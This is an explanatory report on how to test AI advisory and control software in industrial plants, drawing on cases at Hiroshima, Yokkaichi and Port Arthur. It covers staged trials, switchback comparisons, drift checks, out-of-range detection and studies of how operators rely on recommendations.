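The estimated savings in Hiroshima also depend on agreement between the system and skilled operators. Shigemura and colleagues report that the plant used 10.5% less electricity per cubic metre of water in fiscal year 2019 than in 2011, and they calculate the savings on chemicals by comparing 2011 with 2017. Skilled operators achieved these savings themselves, before the system began guiding operation in 2022. Shigemura and colleagues credit the savings to the system by assuming that the plant would return to its 2011 performance without skilled operators, and that the system can fully replace them. With these savings, the system pays for itself in 3.3 years, compared with 22.2 years on labour savings alone.

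A model that agrees with skilled operators is fit to give advice if several conditions hold. The operators must agree with one another, be right, and reach their decisions independently of the model. The plant's records must contain the information the operators use, and the test must include the conditions in which mistakes have serious consequences.

Operators may well disagree with each other. A model that agrees with one engineer 80% of the time does as well as a colleague if two engineers would make the same decision in only 80% of cases, but clearly worse if they would agree in 98%. A fixed target of 80% treats these situations alike, and Shigemura and colleagues do not report how often skilled operators agree. A model trained on several people's decisions could also agree fairly well with all of them without consistently following anyone's method.

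Skilled operators can also be wrong. Shigemura and colleagues acknowledge that their model will reproduce skilled operation on the assumption that the operators always ran the plant correctly. They suggest correcting the training data by lowering the operators' air supply setting where the supply exceeded the calculated requirement for at least two days and the water was comfortably within its targets. A model trained this way would differ from the operators by design, so it would score lower on a test of agreement even where its recommendations saved energy.

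Missing information caused some of the early failures. In fiscal year 2022, agreement on returned sludge in Hiroshima's western lines was below 80%. The operators had considered how much sludge the plant could process, but the model had no suitable data for this. Agreement rose after the developers added estimates of sludge production. At Funabashi, interviews showed that operators were using extra laboratory tests to decide which line needed coagulant most, and adding those results to the model also helped. Agreement tests may be most useful when a low score prompts developers to ask the operators what information they use that the model lacks.

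A model can score well even when it lacks information, because that information may matter only in unusual conditions. The Hiroshima test ran from May to October, so it did not cover winter, when cold water slows the bacteria. The score also leaves out the extra sludge that operators return when the inflow is high, as in heavy rain. Rain is difficult enough to have its own project, NILIM's *Demonstration of Operation Assist System using Artificial Intelligence technique during Rainy Weather*, in which Mitsubishi Electric and its partners developed a separate system at a plant in Aichi. Shigemura and colleagues sensibly advise that people should generally take over when water quality becomes abnormal, so agreement in normal operation supports using the system only under those normal conditions.

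In Hiroshima, operators judged recommendations the system had already made, so it is doubtful that their judgments were independent. Shigemura and colleagues do not describe a step in which operators recorded their own decision first. At Funabashi, operators ran the dosing themselves, so the comparison there is better evidence of what they would have done without the model.

### When the model is better than the expert

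Disagreement may also mean that the model is right. Psychologists studied this in the 1960s and 1970s by fitting simple formulas to experts' judgements alone, without using data on what later happened.

*A case study of graduate admissions* (Dawes, 1971) examined a university committee that selected graduate students. A weighted sum of the information the committee considered predicted students' success better than the committee did, even when the weights were fitted to the committee's own judgements. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (Dawes, 1979) reported that even a sum with equal weights for grades, test scores and the selectivity of the student's college explained 23% of the variation in later faculty ratings, compared with 4% for the committee's ratings.

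A model can outperform the person it copies because people are inconsistent. Suppose the right air flow on ten similar days is 50 units, but an operator sets it to 52 on five of those days and 48 on the other five. A model fitted to these decisions recommends the average, 50. The model is right every day, but its agreement rate with the operator is zero if only differences of less than one unit count as agreement.

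Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, set out to specify when this happens, using clinical psychologists' decisions. One version of the condition follows from splitting each judgement into the part that the model reproduces and the remainder. Let R be the correlation between the judge and the model, r_model the correlation between the model and the true outcome, and r_rest the correlation between the remainder and the true outcome. The judge's own correlation with the outcome is then

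r_judge = R × r_model + √(1 − R²) × r_rest

If R is 0.8 and r_model is 0.6, a remainder with a correlation of 0.1 gives the judge 0.48 + 0.06 = 0.54, so the model predicts better. If the remainder has a correlation of 0.3, the judge reaches 0.48 + 0.18 = 0.66 and beats the model. In general the model wins if

r_rest / r_model < √((1 − R) / (1 + R))

With R at 0.8, the limit is one third. It therefore matters whether the part of the judgement that the model leaves out is mostly noise or contains useful information. It is noise when an operator alternates between 48 and 52, but it is the most valuable part of the decision when an operator sees foam through a sight glass and cuts the feed. The agreement rate can be equally low in both cases.

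This effect will probably be less useful in a plant than in an admissions office. Researchers typically gave the expert and the formula the same recorded information, whereas operators can also use what they hear, smell and learn by asking. The formulas were too simple to copy much of the experts' inconsistency, but a large set of decision trees can learn their habits as well as their skill. The researchers could also check which judgments were right, because students later succeeded or failed. In a plant, nobody sees what the rejected setting would have done. The studies do show, however, that testers cannot assume the model is wrong whenever it disagrees with an expert.

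### After the experts stop deciding

An agreement test requires operators who still make their own decisions. Shigemura and colleagues state that once the system is in use, operators' actions no longer provide correct answers for comparison. Plants must then judge from water quality and similar evidence whether the model still suits current conditions. Shigemura and colleagues advise retraining if the plant struggles to meet its water targets, or if its use of electricity or chemicals rises noticeably and could be reduced.

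The plant exists to deliver clean water, so water quality is in one sense a better measure than agreement. But it is slow to measure, because the standard test for organic pollution takes five days. The result also depends on what flowed into the plant, so dirtier sewage can worsen it even when the advice was good, and a mild season can hide bad advice.

A plant can also waste electricity while producing clean water. Until late August 2023, the model for one of Hiroshima's oxygen settings did not account for a calculated air requirement. Shigemura and colleagues write that the air flow that month was often higher than skilled operators considered right. Over the whole test, though, the plant applied 90% of the recommendations for this setting, and water quality was no worse than when operators ran the plant without the system. The operators' view of the right air flow was therefore important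 evidence, and such evidence is lost when operators stop setting the air flow themselves. Electricity use might eventually have revealed the problem, but only if the plant had a reliable estimate of how much it should have used.

Retraining can make the loss permanent. Once operators follow most recommendations, the archive fills with settings the model recommended, and a new model trained on them learns from the old one. The new model may then agree closely with the records even though no human judgement is left in them. Shigemura and colleagues partly guard against this by telling plants to revise the model's settings before retraining if water quality has declined, but this requires someone who knows what the settings should have been. The system is also meant to train younger staff. As they gradually replace the experts in later tests, their idea of good operation will come partly from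 the model.

### Better ways to use the experts

The simplest way to keep an independent comparison is to hide some recommendations until the operator has recorded a decision. Doing this on one round in five, chosen at random, would give about 114 blind decisions a year for each setting, assuming 11 rounds a week. If operators change the oxygen set point in three rounds out of 11, about 31 of these decisions would be changes, which is enough to notice a serious decline but not a small one. Earlier recommendations will already have influenced the state of the plant and perhaps the operator's habits, so the comparison is not fully independent. But it takes little extra work and gives operators regular practice in making their own decisions.

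A blind panel provides the missing comparison between experts. Three skilled operators could each judge the same 100 rounds without seeing the model's recommendations or one another's answers. If kappa between pairs of operators is about 0.6 and the model reaches 0.6 with each of them, it agrees with them about as well as they agree with one another. If the operators reach 0.9 with each other, a model at 0.6 is probably missing something. Testers can count the model's disagreement with a unanimous panel as a likely error and separately examine the cases where the panel is split. The panel should work in the control room where possible, because experts who see only the recorded data lack the same cues that the model lacks.

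Neither method produces many rare cases, so testers have to stage them. Shigemura and colleagues describe a suitable case, in which a dissolved-oxygen meter that has lost sensitivity reads too low and the model keeps recommending more oxygen. The excess air breaks up the sludge, which then flows out with the treated water. Testers can feed the model a gradually falling reading and see whether it recommends checking the meter. Here the experts can agree on the right answer in advance. For conditions none of them has experienced, such as a record cold spell, they may have little more to go on than the model, so their agreement with it would be weak evidence that it is right.

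Experts can also review the reasons the system displays, which can reveal recommendations that are right by accident. An agreement rate cannot reveal these. At Plant B, the model once set the acidity level for switching on a stirrer slightly too high. The developers traced this to a low hourly flow combined with a high flow over the previous 24 hours, and an experienced operator could say whether that combination should matter. In Hiroshima, however, the displayed reasons come from the Bayesian network, while the decision trees calculate the set point. An operator could agree with the reason for more air and still receive the wrong amount. Reviewers therefore need to see which inputs determined the set point and try changing them. If the ammonia reading doubles and the recommended air flow falls, the experts have found a fault they can explain to the developers.

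## Trials at the plant and what they can show

A model can match skilled operators' decisions and still cause trouble when a crew uses it. Plants limit this risk by testing in stages that give the software increasing influence. They begin with past data and a simulator, then run the software on live data with its recommendations hidden, then show the recommendations to operators. Some go on to let the software control equipment within narrow limits. Plants that only need recommendations can skip this last stage, but it is still useful to understand because the best-documented industrial case included it.

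### The five stages

Testers start with past data because mistakes there do no harm. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) describes an "advisor mode" in which the software steps through data from an old production batch. At each step it receives the recorded readings, calculates its advice and predicts the result. This quickly exposes advice that breaks a limit or changes erratically. The test can't show that the advice would have worked, because the predicted improvement comes from a model built on the same data.

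A low prediction error also doesn't show that a model can predict the effects of actions. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes software that chose set points for the cooling plants of two large sites. The plants' old controller had rarely varied its actions, so models trained on its records often predicted energy use from the other readings alone. The developers found the problem with small tests that any plant could copy. They took a moment when the chillers' set point was 42 °F, used the model to predict how energy use would change at half a degree higher or lower, and compared the predictions with what engineers expected.

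A simulator can show what happens after an operator follows the advice, and testers can try faults that nobody would cause on purpose at the real plant. It can't reveal errors that it shares with the model. Testers should first check that the simulator reproduces disturbances from the plant's records that its builders did not use.

In a shadow test, the software runs on live data while its recommendations stay hidden from operators. It has to cope with frozen sensors, late laboratory results and gaps in the data, which can be large. *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins* (Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic, 2026) used data from Danish wastewater plants, including Avedøre, where 42.6% of the sensor values were missing. A shadow test also gives the cleanest counts of misses and false alarms, because nobody acts on the warnings. But it can't show whether operators would understand the advice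 or whether using it would improve anything.

In an advisory trial, operators see the recommendations and choose whether to follow them. Their reasons for refusing often reveal what the model lacks, which earlier tests can miss completely. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (Gu, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports that operators at one car-parts factory overrode 23% of control models that had passed every accuracy test. This figure is rough, because the sample was only 15 models and 23% of 15 is not a whole number. An advisory trial can't show how the software would perform unsupervised, because operators filter out some of its mistakes.

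In limited closed-loop control, the software adjusts the plant itself, within fixed bounds. Testers can therefore see the effect of every recommendation, including those that operators would have refused, and can watch for small errors that build up. They still learn little about conditions that don't occur during the test.

The plant should decide before each stage what would end it:

| Stage | Stop and go back if |
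|---|---|
| Past data | Advice breaks a limit, or the model gets the direction of an effect wrong |
| Simulator | The simulator cannot reproduce the plant's past disturbances, or the advice makes a fault worse |
| Shadow test | Warnings come too late to use, false alarms exceed the agreed number, or the software gives advice based on faulty readings |
| Advisory trial | Following the advice causes an alarm or a failed product, or operators keep refusing it for the same reason |
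| Limited closed-loop control | An operator has to take over, or the return to normal control fails |

### The column at Yokkaichi

A synthetic-rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, went through most of these stages between 2020 and 2022. It belonged to JSR at the time and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. The figures below come from the plant's owners and Yokogawa, which supplied the software.

One distillation column there purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber. Operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while replacing as much steam as possible with waste heat. Rain or a sudden change in air temperature could upset this balance, and automatic control had not been able to manage these disturbances. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), an article produced with Yokogawa's support,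 the team deliberately chose a task that still needed frequent manual work.

The project began in August 2020. Yokogawa built a simulator of the plant, and a model learned on it by trial and error. Engineers then reviewed the model's actions using plant data and their own knowledge of the process. If they could not explain its behaviour, or the energy benefit was unclear, they trained the model again. Yokogawa (2022) lists some of their questions. With past data, they asked whether control was stable and what the model did when problems had occurred. With live data, they also asked whether the product met its specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the instructions.

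For six months, operators reviewed the recommendations and typed the values they accepted into the control system. The companies do not mention a separate shadow test before this period. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the model then moved the valves itself around the clock for 35 days, without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. It resumed work after a maintenance shutdown, and in March 2023 Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted it. The model had worked across a seasonal temperature range of about 40 °C and used 40% less steam to maintain the level than manual control had. ENEOS Materials said that by 2026 it had run for more than four years.

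The six months of manual entry tested the model on the real column in real weather, with an experienced operator deciding whether to enter each recommendation. If operators used the model around the clock, they made about 17,500 decisions. The companies do not say how many recommendations the operators refused, which is the most useful number the phase could have produced. A refusal rate of 1% would mean about 175 moves that the model would have made but an operator thought were wrong. Some of those refusals may have been mistakes, but engineers would want to examine each one before removing the operator.

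Manual entry also probably left simultaneous moves untested. A member of the plant's staff told Yokogawa that a person cannot operate both valves at once, whereas the model can. Two changes that are harmless a minute apart may have a different effect when made together, and the first real test of this was probably in January 2022.

It is impressive that operators never took over during the 35 days, but the model's performance was not the only reason. Operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was using the valves in ways they had not thought of. It kept running, so the uninterrupted record also depended on the answers they got. The outcome suggests that those answers were right. Researchers who want to learn from operators' doubts should let them stop the software without asking, and record why they did.

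To protect against a serious mistake, fixed rules limited the model's output, alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could return to conventional control. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," said Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials. This was sensible, but the trial did not test those barriers. The companies do not report that an interlock acted during the 840 hours, so the trial is no evidence that one would act soon enough after a bad valve move. That evidence has to come from the plant's hazard study and from tests of the interlocks. Engineers should also check whether the hazard study assumed human operation, since this model makes moves that people would not.

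The move to closed-loop control also called for a new safety assessment. Yokogawa's Hiroshi Tanoguchi says in Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023) that the companies referred to the Japanese government's guidelines on AI reliability to verify the model. But the Liaison Council's March 2021 example covers only the advisory version, in which an operator judges each output. Removing the operator moves the system to a stricter column in the ministries' table.

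### Two warnings at Port Arthur

A trial of a warning system produces far fewer useful cases than the trial at Yokkaichi, where the model had a task to perform every 15 minutes. At TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, a delayed coking unit uses heat to turn heavy oil residue into lighter products. If a boiler fails, steam pressure can drop far enough to trip a compressor, which may shut down the unit and send gas to the flare. In October 2024 the refinery began a pilot of Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant, and in May 2025 it started testing a model that forecasts these pressure drops to give operators time to cut steam to less important equipment.

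Honeywell (2025) announced in November that the system had forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before an alarm. Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026), published in June, reports a gain of 10 to 18 minutes. It quotes Thomas Klein, a process control specialist at the refinery, as saying that operators had acted on at least two alerts, which "validated its real-time useability".

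Two such alerts show that a warning can reach the operators, make sense to them and leave time for action, which is a good reason to continue the trial. They don't show how often the warnings are right or how many pressure drops occur without one, and neither company gives those counts. Even if the five forecast events were the only ones that occurred, a system that misses 45% of events would have about a 1 in 20 chance of forecasting all five.

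Acting on a warning also makes it harder to check whether the warning was right. If operators cut steam use and the pressure holds, they may have prevented a drop, or no drop may have been coming. The refinery could test the warnings by hiding them on randomly chosen days and leaving the ordinary alarms in place. This would cause some avoidable flaring, so it makes most sense early in a trial, before anyone knows whether the warnings help.

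An average warning time can mislead too. Five warnings that came 3, 3, 3, 3 and 48 minutes before an event would average 12 minutes, but if operators need five minutes to cut the steam load, only one came early enough to be useful. The share of events with at least five minutes' warning would be a better measure.

The pilot produced clearer lessons about other models. One predicted drum levels with 75% accuracy, but the refinery dropped it because the timing of a drum switch also depends on things the model does not cover. Another predicts when heater tubes need cleaning. Its accuracy was about the same, but Klein considers it promising. This model updates its prediction every two hours over a cycle of about a month, so a single wrong prediction probably matters less. A test on past data would have given the two models similar scores.

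The length of a trial should depend on how often the events occur. In Control Global's *AI assistant accelerates operator expertise* (2024), Honeywell described pilots of this product that included 6 to 12 weeks of on-site testing. Five events in roughly six months is about one every five weeks, so a test of that length would include one or two.

### Comparing operation with and without advice

The 40% steam saving at Yokkaichi comes from comparing operation before and after the model took over. Comparisons of this kind are common and can be badly wrong. In an invented example, a column processes two kinds of feed, and a plant introduces software whose advice slightly increases steam use with both. The plant compares the 100 days before with the 100 days after:

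| | Steam per tonne of product, no advice | Steam per tonne of product, with advice | Days before | Days after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy feed | 1.00 tonne | 1.02 tonnes | 80 | 20 |
| Light feed | 0.80 tonnes | 0.82 tonnes | 20 | 80 |

Although the advice wasted steam every day, average steam use fell from 0.96 to 0.86 tonnes, an apparent saving of 10%, because the plant received more light feed.

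At Yokkaichi, the comparison covers almost a year and the drop is large, so weather and feed probably don't explain all of it. But part of the drop could come from other changes, such as the extra attention engineers gave the column.

An alternating-period trial gives a fairer comparison. The plant repeatedly switches the advice on and off, so that periods with and without it have a similar mix of feed, weather and crews. In the example, the advice would be on for half of the 20 later days with heavy feed and half of the 80 with light feed. Average steam use would then be 0.86 tonnes with advice and 0.84 without, showing that the advice wastes steam.

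The cooling study used this design for three months at each of its two sites, alternating daily between the software and the usual controller. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each handover, when the plant was still responding to the previous controller. They sorted the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared hours in the same category, and weighted the results by the time spent in each. The software saved 9% at one site and 13% at the other. It set the values itself, so the result doesn't measure the effect of advice, but the same design would if the software advised operators instead. The researchers fixed software faults during the trials and savings grew over time, so it is unclear which version the percentages describe. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) fairly treats the study as two field experiments and not as proof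 of lasting, widespread use.

*Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) describes a trade-off in choosing the length of the periods. Frequent switching balances the conditions better, but each period has to last long enough for earlier effects to fade. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) calculates that if analysts ignore those effects and keep all the data, the error shrinks no faster than 1/∛T, where T is the length of the trial. Halving the error then takes a trial at least eight times as long. Without lingering effects, the error would shrink as 1/√T, and four times as long would be enough. Discarding data after each switch reduces the problem but leaves less data to analyse. If a column takes six hours to settle, switching daily loses a quarter of the data and switching every 12 hours loses half.

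Regular alternation can also coincide with the shift rota, so that one crew always works with the advice. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) avoids such patterns by setting the schedule with coin tosses before the experiment starts. A plant can randomize the schedule separately for each crew, with equal numbers of periods with and without advice. Setting the schedule in advance also stops anyone from switching the advice on only when the plant is running smoothly.

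Operators, however, remember the advice. If the software keeps recommending less steam on cold mornings, they may start using less on days without advice. The difference between days with and without advice then shrinks, and the trial underestimates the benefit. Giving some crews the advice a few weeks later than others reduces this problem, provided the crews don't discuss the advice much.

The plant also has to choose its measures beforehand. If it tracks 20 unrelated measures and the advice affects none of them, testing each at the usual 5% significance level still gives a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have changed. It is safer to name one main measure, such as steam per tonne of good product, along with safety measures such as alarms and limit breaches. The comparison should include all the hours when advice was available, even if operators ignored it, because they may follow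 advice mostly when the plant is calm, and calm hours use less steam anyway.

### Emergencies that don't happen during the trial

If a column floods dangerously once in five years on average, a six-month trial has about a 90% chance of containing no flood, and a 35-day trial about 98%. A flood can be even less likely during a trial because engineers watch the plant more closely and may postpone difficult operations. Operators may also switch the software off as soon as trouble starts. If they do, testers can still run it in the background and record what it would have recommended.

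Simulated faults fill part of the gap. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) connected four language models to a simulated plant with a reactor and a distillation column, and tried 20 scenarios with up to three faults at once. Without intervention, the plant stopped in 18 of them. With three of the models, and a check on each action before it took effect, it stopped in five to eight. With the fourth, Llama 3.2 3B, it stopped in 13 scenarios with no check, seven when fixed rules checked the actions, and 15 when a language model judged them. The difference between 13 and 15 is too small to show that the judge did harm, but it clearly didn't help. Because a check that sounds sensible may achieve nothing, testers need to try the software together with its safety checks.

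In four scenarios with lost condenser cooling, none of the single actions that Vyas and Mercangöz examined could keep the plant running. The best advice then may be to prepare for an orderly shutdown, and evaluators should give the AI credit for recommending it.

These results are optimistic in that the simulation that checked the actions was identical to the simulated plant, whereas a real plant always differs from its simulator. Testers can allow for this by changing only one of the two simulations, for example by adding a fouled heat exchanger or a sensor that reads 2 °C too high. The language models also acted without an operator, so the results don't show how a crew would use the advice. Finding that out requires simulator studies with real operators.

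Replaying a recorded incident exposes software to misleading readings and combinations of faults that nobody would think to simulate. Testers could use the records from the Toledo refinery fire to see whether software picks out the high-flow alarm among the thousands of others. A replay is realistic only up to the point where the software's advice would have changed what happened. If an operator had shut off the flow, the drum's level would no longer have followed the record, and testers would need a simulator to continue. Misra and colleagues state that passing the replayable cases in ADMITBench does not establish that a system is ready for use. Testers should withhold some incidents from developers, who may otherwise tune the software to them.

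The Liaison Council accepts simulated abnormalities in tests if developers fully verify the simulator. It expects an early-warning system to recognise at least the few recorded abnormalities and the obvious simulated ones. This is a weak requirement for software meant to notice faint signs. Testers could start with an obvious leak and make it smaller until the software misses it. Operators would then know, for example, that the software detects leaks above 2% of the flow but not smaller ones.

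### What to test again after a change

A trial provides evidence about one version of the software and one state of the plant, and both can change quickly. Gu and colleagues report that their company, Liveline Technologies, uses more than 200 pairs of models to control the production of polymer car parts. The company retrains the models for each product an average of 3.2 times a quarter, or about once every four weeks. Changes to the equipment or process trigger 68% of the retraining cycles, and declining performance triggers the rest. Only 78% of retrained models pass their tests on past production runs. These are one company's internal figures, and a refinery may change more slowly, but no plant could repeat a six-month advisory trial every four weeks.

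Retraining itself can be very fast. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) gives six and a half minutes for a model trained on two years of data. Showing that the new version is at least as good as the old one takes much longer, so it makes sense to repeat the cheap tests every time and the expensive ones only when the change calls for them:

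| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Retraining | All stored cases, simulated faults and replayed incidents, then a shadow test beside the current version |
| Large repair or new equipment | The simulator against new plant data, the effect of small set-point changes, then a shadow test |
| New feedstock | Whether it lies within the training range, and accuracy on that feedstock alone |
| Drift without a known cause | The sensors first, then the model's forecasts against measurements |
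| New display or wider output limits | An advisory trial |

When two versions run side by side, experts need to review only the cases where the recommendations differ. If the new version often recommends larger changes than the old one, another advisory trial is worthwhile.

The Liaison Council requires a check of an early-warning model's accuracy after every large repair. It also warns that changes to neighbouring equipment can matter, for instance by altering the sunlight or wind that reaches a unit. For software that recommends operating values, it requires an update when equipment or procedures change and asks plants to confirm that raw materials stay within the expected range.

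Yokogawa's accounts of the Yokkaichi plant differ on whether the same AI model stayed in use after a maintenance shutdown. In 2023 the company announced that the model could stay in use after modifications made during a shutdown. In a later case study, it said that a new version with higher stability began operation after the shutdown in April 2022. The statements may refer to different changes. If the version was new, the 35-day test applies to the previous one, and the evidence for the new one starts in April. Publishing a version number with each result would make clear which version was tested.

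A model's accuracy can drift, or decline over time, because the plant changes or because its instruments do. In the cooling study, heat exchangers gradually fouled and recovered at once when cleaned. Temperature readings drifted, then jumped when the sensors were recalibrated. The researchers could see the sensor errors when only one chiller was running, because its outlet temperature should then have matched the temperature in the common pipe. Most plants have similar cross-checks, which are best used before retraining, since a model trained on a faulty sensor may give worse advice once the sensor is repaired.

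Gu and colleagues also compare new sensor data with the training data, partly by means of the population stability index. Analysts divide the readings into ranges and calculate

PSI = Σ (now − then) × ln(now / then)

where "then" is the share of training data in each range and "now" is the share of recent data. If 20% of the training data had cold feed and 80% had warm feed, and the split is now 50:50, the index is 0.3 × ln(2.5) − 0.3 × ln(0.625), or about 0.42. A common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.25 as a large shift. The index covers only the readings, however. If fouling halves the effect of steam on a column, the readings may look familiar while the advice is wrong, so the plant also has to track the errors in the model's forecasts.

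### When the software should say it doesn't know

An advisory system should report when current conditions lie outside its training range. In one of the Liaison Council's examples, from ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks, the system has to output "this is an unknown field" in such conditions. The developers also have to limit how often it classifies unknown conditions as known.

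Checking that each reading lies between its past minimum and maximum can miss combinations of readings that are new to the model. For example, if a column's records contain cold feed only at low production and warm feed only at high production, cold feed at high production is new even though both readings are within their limits. A better method divides each reading by its usual variation and measures the distance from the current conditions to the nearest training record. If that distance is greater than the distance between a training record and its own nearest neighbour in 99% of cases, the system withholds its recommendation and operators return to the normal procedure. The system can also display the reason, such as "no past data for cold feed at this production rate".

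Developers can leave all data on one feedstock out of training, then count how often the system recognises that feedstock as new. They should also count unnecessary refusals, because operators will soon stop consulting a system that rarely gives an answer.

Even under familiar conditions, the advice can be unsafe. Simethy and colleagues point out that some dangerous actions closely resemble past operation, while some useful ones differ greatly from it. Their software screens changes that operators propose at wastewater plants. It simulates the planned change, then checks for consistency by simulating it again in sections that begin and end at events such as a change in the air supply. If the two verdicts differ, the software withholds approval and identifies the event responsible. Without this check, the software would have wrongly approved 187 actions as safe for emissions of nitrous oxide,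 a powerful greenhouse gas. The check stopped 93 of these approvals, but the other 94 still got through. Dividing the same period by repeated halving stopped only 20.

Emergencies are especially likely to lie outside the training range, so a system that correctly withholds advice there will offer no recommendations just when operators most want help. A trial should include this situation, for instance by having a crew handle a simulated fault during which the recommendations disappear.

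## How operators respond to recommendations

A recommendation helps or harms a plant only if operators act on it. In experiments, people usually perform better with an AI system's advice than without it, but they also follow some of its wrong recommendations and reject some of its correct ones. How often they do so varies with their experience, the task and the time they have spent with the system. Plant managers therefore cannot assume that an operator who makes the final decision will catch the system's errors.

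### Reliance that fits the system

Reliance is the extent to which people act on a system's output. It fits the system's actual accuracy if operators follow advice that is right and reject advice that is wrong. Accepting the right share of recommendations is not enough, as an invented example shows:

| | Operators follow it | Operators reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice (180) | 170 | 10 |
| Wrong advice (20) | 12 | 8 |

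A follow rate close to the system's accuracy doesn't show that operators can tell right recommendations from wrong ones. The operators followed 91% of the 200 recommendations, and 90% were right, but they followed 12 of the 20 wrong ones and rejected 10 of the right ones. If rejecting wrong advice always led to a good decision and rejecting right advice to a bad one, they made 178 good decisions, two fewer than if they had followed every recommendation. Under that assumption, and if all mistakes are equally harmful, checking improves the result only when operators reject more wrong recommendations than right ones.

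Psychologists call following wrong advice a commission error. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Both are forms of automation bias. The table leaves out omission errors because they occur when there is no recommendation to accept or reject. If the system misses ten leaks, and operators find four of them but would have found seven without the system, relying on it led them to miss three more leaks.

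Operators can also accept part of a recommended set point. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe a standard measure of this:

Weight of advice = (final value − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement)

An operator who intends to set 11 tonnes of steam, sees a recommendation of 10 and sets 10.6 has given the advice a weight of 0.4. The best weight depends on who is usually more accurate. If the operator's and the system's errors are independent and average out to zero, the weight that minimises the squared error is

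w = (operator's typical error)² / [(operator's typical error)² + (system's typical error)²]

With typical errors of 0.2 tonnes for the operator and 0.1 for the system, w is 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8. The formula fails if both depend on the same faulty thermometer, because their errors are then not independent.

### The simulated control room

Researchers in Turin and Dublin tested AI advice with a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes the full experiment. The 92 volunteers were mostly master's students in chemical engineering (average age 25). The researchers divided them into four groups of 23, each with one more form of support than the last. The first group had ordinary alarms and paper procedures, the second had prioritised alarms, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth also had AI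 advice. The analysis covers 87 of the volunteers.

Two earlier papers compare only the last two groups. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) reports 48 participants, 23 without the AI and 25 with it. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same group sizes but a total of 47. On a scale of 1 to 5, both groups rated their familiarity at an average of 3 for the industry and 2 for control rooms.

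Each participant dealt with three faults, in sessions of 15 to 18 minutes. In one, the automatic nitrogen control that maintains pressure in the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In another, the main nitrogen supply failed, and the participant had to switch to a slow-starting backup. The hardest was a cooling fault with a flood of alarms. Only a field operator could repair it, so the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating in the meantime.

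The AI forecast the plant's state up to ten minutes ahead and displayed the likely fault, its possible consequences and a shortened procedure. For instance, when the nitrogen control failed, the AI recommended switching to manual and setting a flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. A second model, trained by trial and error, narrowed the flow to 5.6. The display showed this value only if it fell within the first model's range.

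Mietkiewicz and colleagues report how long participants took to make their first corrective action:

| Fault | Without AI (seconds) | With AI (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen control | 276 | 107 |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 | 63 |
| Cooling, with alarm flood | 190 | 117 |

The differences for the two nitrogen faults are statistically significant, but the difference for the cooling fault is not. Amazu and colleagues also found that in both nitrogen faults, participants with the AI restored the tank pressure sooner and had fewer alarms. The supply fault also had less serious consequences in the AI group. That group's better "overall performance" is little additional evidence, because the researchers graded performance on these faults by recovery time.

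During the alarm flood, the AI made almost no difference. Participants with the AI acknowledged more alarms, but one difference among about ten measures could easily be due to chance. Mietkiewicz and colleagues list a mean response time of 680 seconds with the AI and 788 without it. Amazu and colleagues treat this measure as survival time, where longer is better, so the AI group may have done slightly worse. Prioritising the alarms seems to have helped more. In the alarm flood, the failure rate was lower with prioritised alarms than with ordinary ones, although participants set the cooling temperature less accurately.

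One likely reason is that operators could not carry out the advice. Abbas and colleagues show that the recommended cooling temperature kept rising and falling, which a computer can follow but a person busy with alarms cannot. They suggest either automating such a task completely or leaving it to the operator. The paper's preprint, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), proposes building the operator's delay into the model, so that a system could recommend a setting that still works if the operator takes a minute to enter it.

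The experiment is also seriously limited as evidence about reliance, because Abbas and colleagues treat the AI's recommended values as optimal and count any departure from them as an error. The results can therefore show participants rejecting good advice, but not whether they would have noticed bad advice. The closest the experiment came to testing this was the nitrogen supply fault, where the software began with the wrong diagnosis but corrected itself after ten seconds.

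### Did the AI make participants less aware?

Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what the plant is doing and what it will do next. Abbas and colleagues say in their abstract that the AI increased it, but in their results they say it was lower with the AI. Mietkiewicz and colleagues also report a drop. They all analysed the same experiment, so the conflict comes from the choice of measures and how the researchers reported them, not from a difference in design.

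After each fault, participants filled in a questionnaire rating the situation and their own attention and understanding, and Mietkiewicz and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups. The researchers also interrupted participants during the faults with questions about monitoring, planning and intervention. The AI group scored significantly lower on these live questions overall, and on monitoring and intervention separately. The live questions are probably the better evidence, because people who have just followed successful advice may overestimate how well they understood the fault. Eye tracking showed that participants with the AI looked mainly at its suggestions and less at the procedures during critical alarms, which may explain their lower scores.

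Within the AI group, however, participants who followed the advice more closely scored higher on the live questions. The two findings are compatible because the comparison between groups estimates the effect of providing the AI, whereas the comparison within the AI group shows which participants did well with it. Capable students may have been better at both entering the recommended values and answering the questions, so the correlation does not show that following advice improves awareness.

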